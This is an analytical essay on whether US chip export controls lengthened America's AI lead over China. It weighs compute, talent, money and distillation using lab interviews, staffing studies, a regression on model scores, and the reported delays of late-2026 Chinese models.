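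DeepSeek's technical papers are less open to this suspicion. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, the company acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and said it planned to increase pretraining. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei's chips is also evidence that a shortage of Nvidia chips can delay a model.

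The most quoted remarks by other Chinese lab leaders come from a conference in Beijing on January 10, 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates an abridged transcript. Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), then technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said US compute might be ten to 100 times China's. Epoch AI puts the ratio at about seven, so Lin's range is too high for the two countries as a whole, but it is possible for some pairs of labs.

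Lin's more useful point was that US labs put a huge amount of compute into research on the next generation of models, while his team used the vast majority of its compute to serve customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025. If a Chinese lab has 3.5 times less compute than OpenAI and uses 80% of it to serve customers, it has almost nine times less for research. Comparing labs by their total chips can therefore understate the gap in research compute.

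Lin told the moderator there was a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and called that very optimistic. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported the figure as less than 20%. Lin gave "historical factors" as a reason and also mentioned American investors' greater appetite for risk, so the 20% does not measure the effect of chips alone.

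Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai), warned at the same event that the gap with the United States might be widening. He argued that most American models are closed, so China's success with open models makes the gap look smaller than it is. News reports often cite his warning alongside the chip shortage, but that was not the reason he gave. Zhipu had just gone public, so Tang had little commercial incentive to talk down Chinese models. Still, the measured lag has shown no clear trend since late 2024.

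Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent, was the most skeptical that compute was the main constraint. He named chip manufacturing, especially lithography, and software as bottlenecks "if compute ultimately becomes the bottleneck", but considered people's attitudes more important. He thought China had an enormous number of strong researchers who quickly reproduce and improve anything shown to work, but too few who will take on problems that might have no solution, such as giving models long-term memory.

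The speakers therefore disagreed about what limits Chinese labs most. Yao's view carries some weight because he has worked in both countries and, unlike Liang, was not asking anyone for money. But labs with few chips have a good reason to avoid risky research. A lab can tolerate more failures if each experiment uses 1% of its compute for the year than if each uses 10%.

### Whether China is short of researchers

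The most detailed data on a Chinese lab's staff come from the Hoover Institution (2026), a think tank at Stanford University. Its researchers Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart counted 356 authors on seven major DeepSeek papers, looked into where each had studied and worked, and found affiliations for 271.

Of those 271, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among all the authors, the share could range from 41%, if all 85 missing authors had been abroad, to 65%, if none had.

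Ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had never had an affiliation outside China. In 2024 Liang said that nobody on the team behind the V2 model had returned from overseas, but the company as a whole has clearly benefited from foreign training. Eighty authors have had a US affiliation. They are the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most now work in China.

Citations are an imperfect measure of skill, and here they partly reflect DeepSeek's own success. The median author's citation count rose from 249 to 681 in a year, largely because many other researchers cited DeepSeek's papers. A few heavily cited researchers also pull up the averages. The first version of *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Johnston and Zegart, 2025) reported that the 31-member core team averaged more than 1,500 citations, about twice its median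 of roughly 700.

Johnston and Zegart argue that US policy focuses on compute and export controls and neglects the competition for talent. They may be right about US policy, but their data don't show that talent is DeepSeek's main constraint. If a Chinese start-up can staff a leading lab mostly with people trained in China, talent is probably not its scarcest resource.

Their figures on returning researchers should be read with caution because everyone in the sample had worked on a DeepSeek paper. Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China, but a sample drawn from a Chinese lab would almost inevitably produce a high share. A sample of authors at a US lab would show most ending up in the United States. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment looked instead at top Chinese AI researchers who were working in the United States in 2019 and found that most of them had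 stayed.

China also trains a large share of the world's AI researchers. Chan (2026) of Brookings told Congress that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Many Chinese researchers work in the United States, however, so the share working for Chinese labs is smaller. Of the 100 most cited AI papers in 2024, 41 were Chinese, up from 33 in 2021, according to Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), which summarizes Stanford's AI Index.

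The same index found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in 2025 alone, so about half of the total decline happened in that one year. These figures cover people from all countries, so they don't show how many researchers stayed in China or returned there, but they suggest that US labs can rely less on recruiting abroad than they used to.

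Many Chinese companies can train a good model, which also suggests that ordinary skill is not scarce. Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that dozens of companies produce competitive models, while mainly three compete at the American frontier. Xiaomi, which makes phones and household goods, released its first MiMo models in 2025. Within 12 months they accounted for nearly a fifth of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models. Popularity there also depends on price, so this share is better evidence that Xiaomi can train a competent model than that it leads the field.

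In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), an unconfirmed translation of the leaked talk, Liang complains that far too many Chinese companies are building the same kind of model and spreading resources thin. He also compares the shortage of AI talent to earlier shortages of web developers and pilots, which ended once enough people had trained. He expects such a shortage to last two or three years and says this one has already eased a great deal.

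In June 2026, DeepSeek was trying to at least double the size of every department, according to *Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI* (Hale, 2026). The hiring push came shortly after a large funding round and a big delivery of chips, which fits the idea that a lab with more compute can make better use of extra staff.

### Experience at the largest scale

Training a model on 100,000 chips takes additional skills because methods that work on a small cluster can fail on a large one. Engineers mostly learn these skills by running large clusters, so a Chinese researcher who has never had access to one can be as able as a researcher at OpenAI and still lack them.

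In 2024, Liang roughly estimated that the best Chinese labs needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. At the growth rates used earlier, needing four times the compute amounts to a lag of about seven months, which is as long as the whole average lag. If his estimate was right, talent, or at least knowledge, was as important as chips.

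That estimate is old, and DeepSeek has since introduced many efficiency methods. By 2026 Liang was telling investors that US companies had not learned to control costs as well because they didn't have to. But in the same 2024 interview he also said that Chinese companies did not know how to organize talented people for innovation, a problem that more chips would not necessarily solve.

DeepSeek's researchers reportedly spend no more than half of their time on assigned tasks and choose the rest themselves, as long as enough compute is available. Some of this work needs very little compute. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that exploring how models might learn continually takes ideas more than chips. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that compute explains every difference with the United States.

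High-quality data has become another bottleneck. Liang said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labeling data, work that American labs often buy from specialist companies. He gave inconsistent reasons, saying in one answer that DeepSeek couldn't afford as much expert labeling as US labs, and in another that the limit was time, because Chinese labs had been doing this seriously for only about half a year. Either way, labeling leaves these researchers less time for research.

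Moonshot's Kimi K3 was ahead of Meta and xAI in Epoch's September data, even though Moonshot had much less compute. Moonshot must have made up for this with better methods, better decisions or more help from other companies' models, so skill can outweigh a large difference in compute between two labs. A lack of skill is a less convincing explanation for the whole Chinese industry's lag, because China has many skilled teams and none had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic by September.

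### Dividing performance between compute and skill

Statistics can in principle separate compute from skill. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Matthias Mertens and colleagues at MIT collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted the equation

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder.

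The left side is the log-odds, so the same increase raises a score more in the middle of the range than near 100%. Ten times as much training compute adds 0.79, which would take a model from 50% to 69%. The period term accounts for methods that spread to everyone, and the developer term accounts for whatever makes one company's models consistently better than expected from their compute.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the differences in scores and the developer explains 14% to 18%. Almost half remains unexplained. Models from the same company also differ in how efficiently they use compute. After adjusting for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

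Compute matters much more at the frontier, where the study attributes 80% to 90% of performance to it. This figure comes from comparing the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

| Source of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's advantage over Meta | +0.3 |
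| Everything specific to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

(The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.) Both models are American, so the 80% to 90% describes how the frontier advanced, not how much of the US lead over China compute explains.

The estimate for GPT-4.5's compute also looks too high. OpenAI has not published the figure, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations, enough for 40 of the frontier-scale runs described earlier. That would have required 1.2 million H100s running for more than three months. OpenAI released the model in February 2025, when it probably had fewer than half a million of them. An overestimate would explain the strange −1.3, which implies that GPT-4.5 was very inefficient. If the run used a tenth as much compute, compute's contribution would fall to about 2.1, which is still most of the improvement.

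The developer terms allow a more direct comparison between countries. The table expresses them as each company's compute efficiency relative to DeepSeek, first for all 809 models and then for only the 61 largest from major developers.

| Developer | All models | Largest models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Anthropic | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Google | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Meta | 2.1 | 0.1 |

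The efficiency figures are far too uncertain to support the lag formula's estimate that OpenAI's advantage over DeepSeek is worth seven months or more. Alibaba's estimated efficiency ranges from about a sixth of DeepSeek's to three times DeepSeek's, depending on which models are included. The 95% interval for OpenAI's efficiency runs from about a fifth of small developers' efficiency to more than 500 times it.

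The developer term doesn't measure talent alone either. It includes better data and the use of stronger models as teachers, so a lab that distills from Claude would appear more skillful. The compute in the equation covers only the training of each model, not the experiments beforehand, so a company that uses many chips to discover a better method gets credit for skill. The study also leaves out reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, and its data end before most of the models that now matter.

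Compute remained the main source of progress at the frontier when the researchers excluded closed models that relied on outside estimates. But the study can't show whether DeepSeek would gain more from doubling its chips or from hiring OpenAI's best engineers.

### Money as a third limit

Chinese labs also have less money. Stanford's AI Index puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese figure greatly understates the country's spending, because it leaves out what large companies spend from their own profits and what the state provides. Alibaba alone plans to spend over $53 billion on AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, more than the Index's figure for all of China.

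Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan. That is an average of more than $160 billion per company, about nine times Alibaba's annual rate. Chinese state funds don't make up the difference, since they invested $184 billion in AI between 2000 and 2023, an average of less than $8 billion a year.

DeepSeek's financial position has changed since Liang said money was not the problem. The Information (2026) reported that DeepSeek relied entirely on his wealth until the spring of 2026, and that Anthropic's Mythos prompted it to look for outside investors. It raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang. That round equals about 60% of the private AI investment that Stanford counted in China in 2025.

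Liang reportedly told the investors that even this would not be enough. The largest US models use roughly 800 billion weights per token, he said, and DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one that size even if it spent all the new money on compute. By the six-operations rule, training such a model on 35 trillion tokens would take 1.7 × 10^26 operations, which about 50,000 H100s could do in a little over three months. At $27,000 each, the chips would cost about $1.4 billion, less than a fifth of what DeepSeek raised.

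His claim is more plausible at Chinese prices. By October 2026 an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China cost more than 6 million yuan, so 50,000 chips would cost at least 37.5 billion yuan, three-quarters of the new money. DeepSeek would also have to pay for buildings, electricity, staff and all the experiments before the final run, so the chip shortage, by raising prices, would leave it short of money.

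Chan attributes the start-ups' lack of compute to both the export controls and limited capital. China's largest technology companies are probably limited more by the supply of good chips than by money, since ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could afford to order more than $35 billion of Nvidia's graphics cards in 2026.

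## Whether the controls lengthened the US lead

The controls have probably lengthened the US lead in AI by one to six months, but no available test can prove it. Chinese labs would probably have trailed anyway, because they also have less money and less experience with very large training runs.

### The comparison that matters

The effect of the controls is the difference between China's current lag and the lag it would have had without them. If Chinese models trail by seven months but would otherwise have trailed by two, the controls added five months. If they would have trailed by seven months anyway, the controls added nothing. The length of the lag alone therefore doesn't show whether the controls had an effect, since Google and Meta have also trailed by months without any controls.

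People on both sides often fail to compare what happened with what would have happened without the controls. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes how critics took Huawei's new phones as proof that the controls had failed, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the controls were working because the phones' chip was "years behind" American ones. Neither argument accounts for what Huawei would have sold if TSMC had still made its chips.

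*The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, makes a similar point using solar panels and electric cars. Chinese companies came to lead both industries without a US ban like the one on chips, so the growth of a Chinese industry after a ban is weak evidence that the ban caused it.

The answer also depends on which controls are counted. *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under US pressure. With more of these machines and more state money, SMIC might have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. The sale was blocked before the October 2022 rules, so an assessment of those rules alone should attribute less of China's chip shortage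 to them.

### The case that the controls lengthened the lead

Supporters argue that the controls left Chinese labs with fewer chips and therefore weaker models, and that China's workarounds haven't made up the loss. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case in an essay in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. He argued that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the normal decline in AI costs, and that future models would need millions of chips, which well-enforced controls could keep from China.

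McGuire goes further, saying that the US edge comes entirely from computing power because China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. If he is right, chips explain nearly the whole lag. The controls would still not explain all of it, since US companies would probably have bought more chips than Chinese companies even without the controls.

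The controls have clearly reduced the quality of the chips China can buy legally. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) calculates that the best unrestricted chip has up to 3.54 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the best one allowed under the 2022 rules, and 23.6 times under those in force in 2025. The ratios match a comparison of Nvidia's B300 at 4-bit precision with the H800 and the H20. They compare single chips and assume that nobody evades the rules, so they are weak evidence of China's total computing power.

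Critics reply that the controls leak. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, cite Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, a model the company could run on H20 chips, which needed no license at the time. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) agrees that DeepSeek benefited from smuggling, slow updates to the rules and weak checks on TSMC, but concludes that Washington should close the gaps. Leaks weaken the controls, but they don't show that the controls have no effect.

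The link between chips and capability is harder to dismiss. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Congress that there was some merit to the claim that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but that DeepSeek had not shown that labs could do without huge numbers of advanced chips. In The Cipher Brief, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project called DeepSeek's engineering impressive but warned against treating efficient algorithms as a substitute for computing power.

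The Internet Governance Project (2025) takes the opposite view, reporting one researcher's account of Chinese labs replacing chips with better software. The account is plausible, but US labs can use most of the same methods.

A better objection, from CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, is that China doesn't need as many chips as the United States, only a "critical mass". The paper argues that China could match a training cluster of about 100,000 chips, and perhaps ones several times larger. Pooling that many chips could produce a competitive model even under strict controls. But the paper also projects that a frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue, so the critical mass keeps rising.

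The United States still has about five times as much computing power as China, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The shortage has also limited service to customers. After releasing GLM-4.7 in December 2025, Zhipu cut daily new sign-ups for its coding product to 20% of their earlier level, according to a 2026 Asia Society commentary.

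AI Frontiers accepts that the controls badly hurt Chinese chipmaking and may have limited how widely Chinese companies can offer their models, but concludes that the chip controls have not seriously slowed improvements in model quality, because Chinese models score close to American ones. A small gap doesn't show this, since the gap might have been even smaller without the controls. The commentary considers what SMIC would have become without the controls but doesn't do the same for DeepSeek or Alibaba.

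### The case that the controls backfired

Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying they had energized Chinese rivals and brought them government support. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has defended selling China older Nvidia chips as a way to take customers from Huawei. According to the Asia Society commentary, the analyst Paul Triolo would go further and return to roughly the pre-2022 rules.

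Critics' strongest argument is that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. But the Asia Society commentary says that Beijing has pursued chip self-sufficiency since 2014 and has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it. It also says that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and yields about a third as many good chips. Buying inferior chips puts a Chinese lab at a disadvantage today, even if the money helps Huawei improve later ones.

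Another argument is that lost sales leave US companies with less to spend on research. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that a complete break with China would cost US chip firms about $77 billion in sales in the first year. Such a break would be much more drastic than the actual controls, and in the same model firms in mainland China gain only $9 billion. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined the research spending, patents and earnings calls of 30 leading US and allied chip companies since 2017 and found no substantial evidence of damage. The boom in AI chips could be hiding some harm, since companies can lose Chinese customers and still grow.

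Critics also say that chip scarcity pushed China toward efficient, open models that developers everywhere can use. This could weaken the US position even if China stays the same number of months behind. The controls could therefore have lengthened the US lead by slowing China's best models and also made that lead less valuable.

### Buying time at a price

Many analysts accept both effects but disagree about which is larger. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* says the controls limit China's access to advanced technology in the short term but inadvertently encourage a more unified and ambitious push to build a Chinese chip industry. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle on November 27, 2026, said much the same about the latest restrictions.

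The controls would eventually shorten the US lead only if Chinese factories came to supply more computing power than China would have had, without the controls, from imports and its own factories combined. Judging by Epoch's projections for Huawei, that is unlikely before 2030. The outlook after 2030 is much less certain, especially if China develops its own extreme ultraviolet machines. The case for the controls is therefore stronger if the decisive advances in AI come before 2030 than if the contest lasts decades.

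The pseudonymous writer Gwern suggested in 2024 that the controls might not matter much. He made what he called an extreme case, for the sake of argument, that sanctions hurt Chinese labs but lifting them would not change the overall situation, because the main problem was weak Chinese demand for AI chips. This argument was more plausible when chips were cheap in Chinese wholesale markets than after prices rose in 2026.

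### The lag before and after 2022

There is no good series of measurements for comparing the lag before and after the first rule, but a single example suggests that it used to be longer. In August 2022 researchers at Tsinghua University released GLM-130B and reported that it beat the original GPT-3, then 26 months old, on several English tests. Since 2023 the lag has averaged about seven months, so it appears to have shrunk under the controls.

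OpenAI released ChatGPT 54 days after BIS released the first rule, and Chinese companies then put far more money and people into language models. That investment would have shortened China's lag with or without export controls, possibly by more without them, so the shorter lag doesn't mean the controls helped China catch up.

The controls were also slow to take effect. The first tight limit on new chips came in October 2023, and most of its effect should appear between late 2024 and 2026. The time Chinese models took to match American ones shows no clear trend in those years. Either the controls had little effect, or they offset other changes that were helping China, such as distillation and rented chips. The measured lag is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

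### What China would have bought

A more direct approach is to estimate how many chips China would have had without the controls and put that number into the lag formula. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China. If China had bought the same share of the 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) sold worldwide by the end of 2025, it would have had 4 million to 5 million of them, rather than the roughly 2 million in the country.

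A more cautious estimate is based on what Chinese companies have tried to spend. They ordered $35 billion of Nvidia graphics cards in 2026, and that money would have bought about 1.3 million H200s at $27,000 each. The table is based on the assumption that any extra chips for China would have reduced every other country's purchases by the same percentage.

| Assumption | H100e in China | US advantage | Lag added by the controls |
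|---|---|---|---|
| Actual stock, end of 2025 | 2 million | 7 to 1 | |
| $35 billion more in H200s | 3.3 million | 3.9 to 1 | 3 months |
| China buys 20% of world sales | 4 million | 3.1 to 1 | 4 months |
| China buys 25% of world sales | 5 million | 2.3 to 1 | 5.5 months |

These figures exclude the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Many of those companies would have bought chips if they had been able to, so the rentals partly replace lost purchases. Counting about 800,000 rented H100e as part of China's actual stock cuts the estimates to between one and four months.

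China's share of world sales might also have fallen without the controls, since American demand grew sharply after 2022. McGuire says US cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors. He attributes the gap mainly to the Chinese companies' lack of chips, which would make it an effect of the controls. But Chinese AI companies also earn much less from customers, and Chinese investors take fewer risks, so Chinese spending would probably have lagged anyway.

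The estimates could also be too low because they leave out the chips SMIC might have made with better machines and the ones TSMC would have made for Huawei. If AI Frontiers is right about SMIC, the full set of restrictions since 2018 deprived China of much more computing power than the lost Nvidia sales did.

### Labs with and without Nvidia chips

Another test is to compare Chinese labs that depend on Nvidia chips to different degrees. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which relied largely on chips rented abroad, came much closer to the frontier than LongCat 2.0, which Meituan says it trained on Chinese chips. The difference fits the view that access to Nvidia chips matters.

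This is weak evidence, because the labs didn't get their chips at random. A strong lab attracts investors who can pay for good chips, so its models might have been better on any hardware. Meituan is a delivery company with other priorities. Moonshot also appears to have learned a lot from American models. According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic linked Moonshot in September 2026 to more than 23 million exchanges with Claude, up from the 3.4 million Anthropic had reported in February.

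Z.ai might become a better comparison, since Constantin reports that it has partly switched on its own data center with Chinese chips. A fair test would compare the same lab before and after such a move, with its staff, data and access to US models largely unchanged. No lab near the frontier has provided such a test so far.

### Studies of controlled companies

Economists have better data on the many ordinary companies that US controls have affected. They usually use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an outcome at affected companies with the change at similar unaffected ones. If revenue fell by 30% at affected companies and rose by 10% at the others, the estimated effect is a fall of roughly 40 percentage points. This works only if the outcome would have changed equally in both groups without the controls.

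*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 US rule on goods with military uses. The government proposed restricting 77 categories of goods, then dropped 18, which gave the researchers an unusually good comparison group. Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods increased their research spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41%, relative to companies that had imported goods in the dropped categories. The increase came mainly from private companies and also appeared in granted patents.

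Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies, but only from about 0.02 to about 0.09 applications per company a year. The suppliers had to be identified from tax records that began in 2014, which could leave out companies that failed in the meantime.

This is good evidence that cutting off imports makes companies do more research. It doesn't show that they ended up with better technology than if they had kept importing, because a company that spends years inventing a replacement for a part it used to buy may still be worse off. Liu and colleagues leave open whether productivity rose.

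*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) measured what happened to 149 Chinese companies after BIS put them on the Entity List. Most US exports to a listed company require a license.

| Outcome | Average change in the years after listing |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −58% |
| Total assets | −36% |
| Employees | −33% |
| Profit | No significant change |
| Solvency ratio | No significant change |

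Listing reduced companies' revenue by an estimated 35% in the first year and 82% after five years. The five-year figure covers only companies that BIS listed before 2020. The sample also includes only companies with at least three years of data after listing, so any that quickly went bankrupt are missing. But unlisted Chinese rivals may have taken some of the lost business, in which case China as a whole lost less than the listed companies did.

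Studies disagree about whether companies innovate more after being listed. Albertson and colleagues cite several papers that found more research and patenting after a listing, but Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase in research spending in data from 2015 to 2022. A company can lose revenue and still put a larger share of what remains into research, so the revenue and innovation results are compatible.

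These studies are of limited use for judging the effect on AI. None of them measured AI models, and the Entity List, unlike the chip rules, targets companies by name, which can deter customers as well as suppliers. Controls can hurt companies and encourage research at the same time, so more Chinese patents or papers on efficiency would not show that the controls had backfired.

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often developers copied software projects on GitHub in the weeks around four US policy events between 2022 and 2024. Around these events, weekly copies per language-model project rose by 0.143 in the group they associate with China and by 0.012 in the American group. They also found that Chinese research on compression, efficient inference and similar topics grew relative to American research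 after the 2022 controls.

Jin and colleagues describe these patterns as associations, and there are good reasons not to claim more:

- They assigned developers to countries by the time of day. GitHub records times in Universal Time, so their "China" hours also include most of the European working day and the morning on the US East Coast.
- One of the four events, the CHIPS Act, was mainly a subsidy for American chipmaking. Another came on December 2, 2024, and DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks later, which would have increased interest in language models anyway.
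- They measured research by the difference in the number of contributions, not by each topic's share. If China's count on a topic rises from 100 to 200 and America's from 80 to 160, the difference doubles from 20 to 40 although neither country has changed its priorities.

### The delays of late 2026

The autumn 2026 restrictions are the closest thing to an experiment on leading Chinese labs. OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distill in September, and the US rule on rented chips took effect on November 19. A week later, Reuters reported that both changes were affecting Chinese labs.

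Z.ai missed its planned November release date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One source partly blamed the safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source said the new chip rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an older model with 750 billion parameters.

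Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. In that case, Kimi K4 would arrive around the middle of 2027. Constantin reports that the company has turned to Google's and Meta's models for distillation, plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, and is trying harder to rent chips in Europe, where the license rule also applies.

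If Moonshot released a model in July 2027 instead of January without improving it, the model would be six months further behind at release. The effect on China's overall lag would be smaller if Moonshot used the extra time to improve the model or if another Chinese lab took the lead.

These reports are the most direct evidence yet that US restrictions can delay leading Chinese models, but all the details come from insiders, as KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) points out. Moonshot's figure is a forecast that depends on a complete cutoff, which had not happened by early December. Labs also miss deadlines for ordinary technical reasons, and they have an incentive to blame US restrictions because admitting to a failed training run is more embarrassing.

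The timing makes it hard to separate the causes of these delays. Z.ai missed its November date too early for the chip rule to be the main cause, so that delay is stronger evidence about distillation. Moonshot's forecast concerns chips, but a source also said the safeguards had already slowed Moonshot's work. DeepSeek's nine-month estimate covered only distillation. Adding these delays together could count the same lost time twice, because a lab that can't copy training data needs more computing power to produce its own.

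According to Nanos and colleagues, Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they can't ship servers already on order, and banks have put loans for related projects on hold. Some of this may be a reaction to the scandal around Nvidia and fear of future rules, rather than to the text of the current rule.

Comparing labs in 2027 could help separate the effects of restricting chips from those of restricting distillation. Moonshot depends heavily on rented chips, while Z.ai owns some Chinese chips, and both have lost easy access to Claude and GPT models. If Moonshot falls behind Z.ai after February 17, when existing data centers need licenses, chip restrictions would be the likelier cause. If both labs slow down about equally, the likelier cause would be reduced distillation. However, two labs are a tiny sample, and Z.ai's own expected delay suggests that it uses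 foreign chips too.

### Homegrown and US-derived capability

A Chinese model can be only a few months behind US models and still depend heavily on American inputs. Part of its capability is homegrown, meaning that Chinese labs could achieve it with Chinese chips and their own data and methods. The rest comes from Nvidia chips, whether bought, smuggled or rented, and from the outputs of US models.

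Without foreign chips and distillation, China would trail by much more than the measured seven months. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies made only about a third of the computing power China could use at the end of 2025. Under the formula, losing the other two-thirds would add about five and a half months to the lag. If distillation is worth another three to six months, as DeepSeek's researchers think, purely homegrown models would trail by roughly 16 to 19 months. The gap would probably be even larger, because many of the Chinese companies' chips contained processors that TSMC had made in Taiwan.

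This matters most if US labs slow down, a possibility Parrack examined in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* Even if the US lead is seven months, China wouldn't necessarily catch up during a seven-month pause. A lab that mainly copies the leader can approach its level but can't pass it that way, and if the leader stops improving, the follower soon has nothing new to learn from it. A lab with its own chips and ideas would keep improving.

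The formula can give a rough idea of the difference. Suppose US labs stop improving their models while China is seven months behind. If Chinese labs' computing power kept growing fourfold a year and their methods improved as fast as before, they would catch up in seven months. The table shows what happens if they can add only Chinese-made chips, which would increase China's stock about 1.55-fold a year, or if their methods improve half as fast (on a logarithmic scale) without new American work to learn from.

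| | Methods improve at the usual rate | Methods improve half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power grows 4-fold a year | 7 months | 9 months |
| Computing power grows 1.55-fold a year | 11 to 12 months | 18 months |

The real times could be shorter if China concentrated its existing chips in one lab, or longer because Chinese labs would have to find out for themselves which ideas work at the largest scale. In this model, chip supply matters more than the flow of ideas. If American labs paused while Nvidia kept selling to China, the US lead would disappear several months sooner than if the chip controls held.
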